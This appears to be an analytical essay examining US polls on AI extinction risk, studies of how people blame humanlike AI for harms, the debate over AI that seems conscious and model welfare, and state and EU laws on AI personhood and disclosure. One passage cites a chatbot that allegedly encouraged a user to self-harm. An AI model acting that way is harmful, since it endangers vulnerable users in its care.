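In an online poll of 2,064 US adults, conducted by Public First and published by Politico in September 2026, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. This included 17 percent who called it "almost certain", 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22 percent saw very little risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

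The majority described as "terrified" includes people who chose "moderate". Without them, the figure is 37 percent. As with the ChatGPT headlines, whether the result is a majority depends on where the writer sets the cut-off.

The phrase "almost certain" is also ambiguous. Landymore writes that 17 percent are almost certain AI *could* wipe everyone out, while Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports that they think our demise *is* almost certain. A person can be sure that AI will be powerful enough to destroy humanity but doubt that it ever will. Asking for the probability of human extinction from AI by a given year would remove the ambiguity.

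Other polls produced very different figures. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults about their concern over AI in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
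| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Events may explain some of the gap. The week before the Politico poll, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. But the two September polls also differ by 10 points, though they were only weeks apart. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, so a question about concern will usually get more agreement than one about likelihood.

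These polls show that people fear AI, but not that they fear it because they see a mind in it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Someone who worries about criminals or governments using AI need not attribute agency to it.

The AIMS trend is also evidence against the idea that people fear AI because they believe it has feelings, since worry rose while belief in sentient AI stayed flat. Attributing agency to AI could still have contributed, because ratings of its analytical thinking rose between 2021 and 2023. Politics could also have contributed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went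 from 45 to 44 percent. An explanation based only on AI's growing abilities would have to account for this difference.

There is little sign that denying understanding makes people complacent. In a poll from mid-2026, YouGov (2026) found that 83 percent of Americans agreed with a statement from Pope Leo XIV that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. If 83 percent of the public hold that view and 63 percent see at least a moderate risk of destruction, the two groups must overlap by at least 46 percent:

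83 + 63 − 100 = 46

This calculation is only a rough guide, because it combines two separate polls and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. The pope's statement also concerns matters many people consider distinctively human. Someone who denied that AI understands computer code might well be less worried about cyberattacks. To test this, a survey could ask the same people what AI understands, what it can do and how dangerous it is.

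Fear of extinction does not seem to make AI a political priority either. In the survey that Jain reports, 6 percent of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely without listing AI. About 2 percent did both. Roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely made AI a priority, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else. Given the rounding, there may be no real difference.

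More people support restrictions when a pollster asks about them directly. In the Politico poll, 48 percent favoured pausing development and 31 percent continuing it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. A legislator who relied on these answers alone could easily overestimate how many people will base their vote on the issue.

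### Who gets the blame

When an AI system causes harm, people who see a mind in it may blame it and place less blame on the humans responsible. Joo (2024) tested this in three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, using data from early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

In the first study, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software labelling Black people as gorillas. They divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. On average, the AI received 8 percent, the programmer 40 and the company 35. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 points less for the company.

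The next two studies varied the description of the AI. In one, an AI decided who received COVID-19 vaccines. Some participants read that it was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who likes coffee and has a dog, while others read about the same system without a name or personality. Participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. In the last study, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some participants read that it was called Tony, played guitar and could make intentional decisions. All participants again divided 100 percent of the fault among the parties.

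| | Humanlike AI | Plain AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings: AI's fault (1 to 7) | 3.03 | 2.36 |
| Separate ratings: company's fault (1 to 7) | 6.04 | 5.63 |
| Fixed total: AI's share | 10% | 6% |
| Fixed total: company's share | 23% | 29% |

In all three studies, perceiving more mind in the AI led participants to blame it more. The evidence that this reduces the company's blame is much weaker. When shares of blame had to add up to 100, any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. When participants could blame each party as much as they liked, describing the AI as humanlike did not reduce the company's blame and, if anything, slightly increased it.

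With the total blame fixed, the company's share fell by about 6 points, but the AI's rose by only 4. Most of the difference went to the programmer, so some of the blame shifted from one human party to another.

The last study also used one-tailed tests, which test for a difference in only one direction. By the usual two-tailed standard, neither the increase in blame for the AI nor the decrease for the company would have been significant. A one-tailed test is defensible for the AI, because Joo had predicted that it would receive more blame, but harder to defend for the company, because Joo had not predicted which human party would receive less.

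Other research also found increased blame for the machine. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reviews experiments in which people blamed a humanlike robot for failure more than a machinelike one. In another experiment, people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomous behaviour had not affected the result. But some of the vehicle studies that Joo reviews found that people placed more blame on manufacturers or governments when a crashed car seemed more autonomous. Manufacturers may seem more responsible in these cases because they chose to let the car act alone.

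Which result matters more depends on what people are deciding. When a court divides compensation between defendants, the total is fixed, so a larger share for one means a smaller share for another. Public anger has no fixed total, so people can blame an AI without blaming its owner any less. A new experiment could have people make both kinds of judgment. With about 136 people in each group, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the company's blame as large as the one in the last study.

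### The dispute over AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should not build AI that seems conscious. He saw no evidence that existing systems are conscious, but expected that developers could soon build ones that convincingly appear to be. He thought many people would then believe these systems are conscious and campaign for AI rights, which would distract from the needs of humans and animals. He therefore called research on the welfare of AI models premature and dangerous.

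*A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that giving AI systems legal protection as conscious beings could make it ethically and legally difficult to stop a harmful one. It cites a chatbot that allegedly encouraged a user to self-harm. The argument's force depends on how strong the protections are. The law protects dogs from cruelty but still lets people restrain a dangerous one, and it could treat AI similarly.

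In April 2025, Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare, citing disagreement among scientists about whether AI systems could be conscious or have experiences that matter morally. That August, it let two Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, while stating that it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. The reasoning is that a precaution that takes little effort can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to help anyone.

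Suleyman and Anthropic disagree more about which mistake would be worse than about whether today's AI is conscious. Suleyman worries most about people wrongly treating machines as conscious, while Anthropic gives more weight to the risk of neglecting a being that can suffer. Suleyman's argument is about how AI appears, so it would apply even if some AI were conscious. Anthropic's is about whether AI can suffer, which doesn't depend on whether it seems conscious to the public.

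So far, moral concern for sentient AI has fallen in the AIMS survey even as chatbots have become more fluent, which is the opposite of the shift Suleyman feared. The campaign he predicted is still possible, because a small, committed group can influence companies or courts without broad public support.

Anthropic's precautions could also affect what people believe about Claude. A user who learns that Claude can leave an abusive conversation may conclude that it minds the abuse. The effect of the companion video on ratings of LLMs makes this plausible. An experiment could describe the same feature to one group as a welfare measure and to another as a way to enforce the rules, then compare how much feeling the two groups attribute to Claude.

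### Laws on personhood and disclosure

Legal personhood does not require a mind. Companies, for example, are legal persons, so they can own property, make contracts and be sued. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Parliament wanted to make robots responsible for damage they cause, not to protect their feelings. The request was not binding, and the EU's 2024 AI Act does not create such a status.

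This proposal shows how blame and personhood could be connected. If people blamed an AI more and its owner less, they might accept a law that made the AI legally liable. But an AI without money or insurance could not compensate anyone, so such a law could protect its owner at the victims' expense. This is speculation, since the blame studies did not cover personhood or liability law.

Some American states have barred legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law provides that artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". A 2024 Utah law bars government bodies from recognising AI, land and bodies of water, among other things, as legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 went further and proposed declaring AI systems nonsentient by law. Legislatures can decide legal questions such as who may own property, but such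 a declaration would not settle whether AI systems have feelings.

Idaho's law was passed before ChatGPT was released, so it cannot have been a response to people seeing a mind in that chatbot. Both the Idaho and Utah lists include parts of nature, for which campaigners elsewhere have won legal rights, which suggests that the legislators were concerned with more than AI. The Ohio bill addresses AI sentience more directly, but its text alone does not show whether public belief prompted it.

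Disclosure laws deal with a simpler problem, that people may not realise they are talking to a machine.

| Law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| California's companion chatbot law (2025) | Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and by default must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours |
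| New York's AI companion law (2025) | Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues |

These notices can correct users who think they are talking to a human, but many people who attribute a mind to AI already know it is not human. Everyone who rated ChatGPT's consciousness for Colombatto and Fleming, for example, knew that it was an AI. A notice may still change how people feel about a reply, since labelling one as AI-written made readers feel less heard.

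The video about next-word prediction did not lower people's ratings of the chatbot's mental capacities, so a legislature that wanted to change attributions might not succeed by requiring a notice that explains how the chatbot works. It could instead regulate design, since warmth, personal conversation and memory all made AI assistants seem more conscious in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. But those features also help make a chatbot pleasant and useful, so restricting them would make it worse for users in a way that a short notice would not.

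To show that attributions affect public policy, researchers would have to connect particular beliefs to particular decisions. Polls alone can't do this, because they show which policies people support but not whether beliefs about AI minds led any government to act. Researchers could search hearing transcripts and sponsors' statements for claims that voters see minds in AI, then check whether those claims appeared before a bill or only in its defence. They could also show accurate polling on AI sentience to a randomly chosen group of legislators and compare their votes with those of the other legislators.
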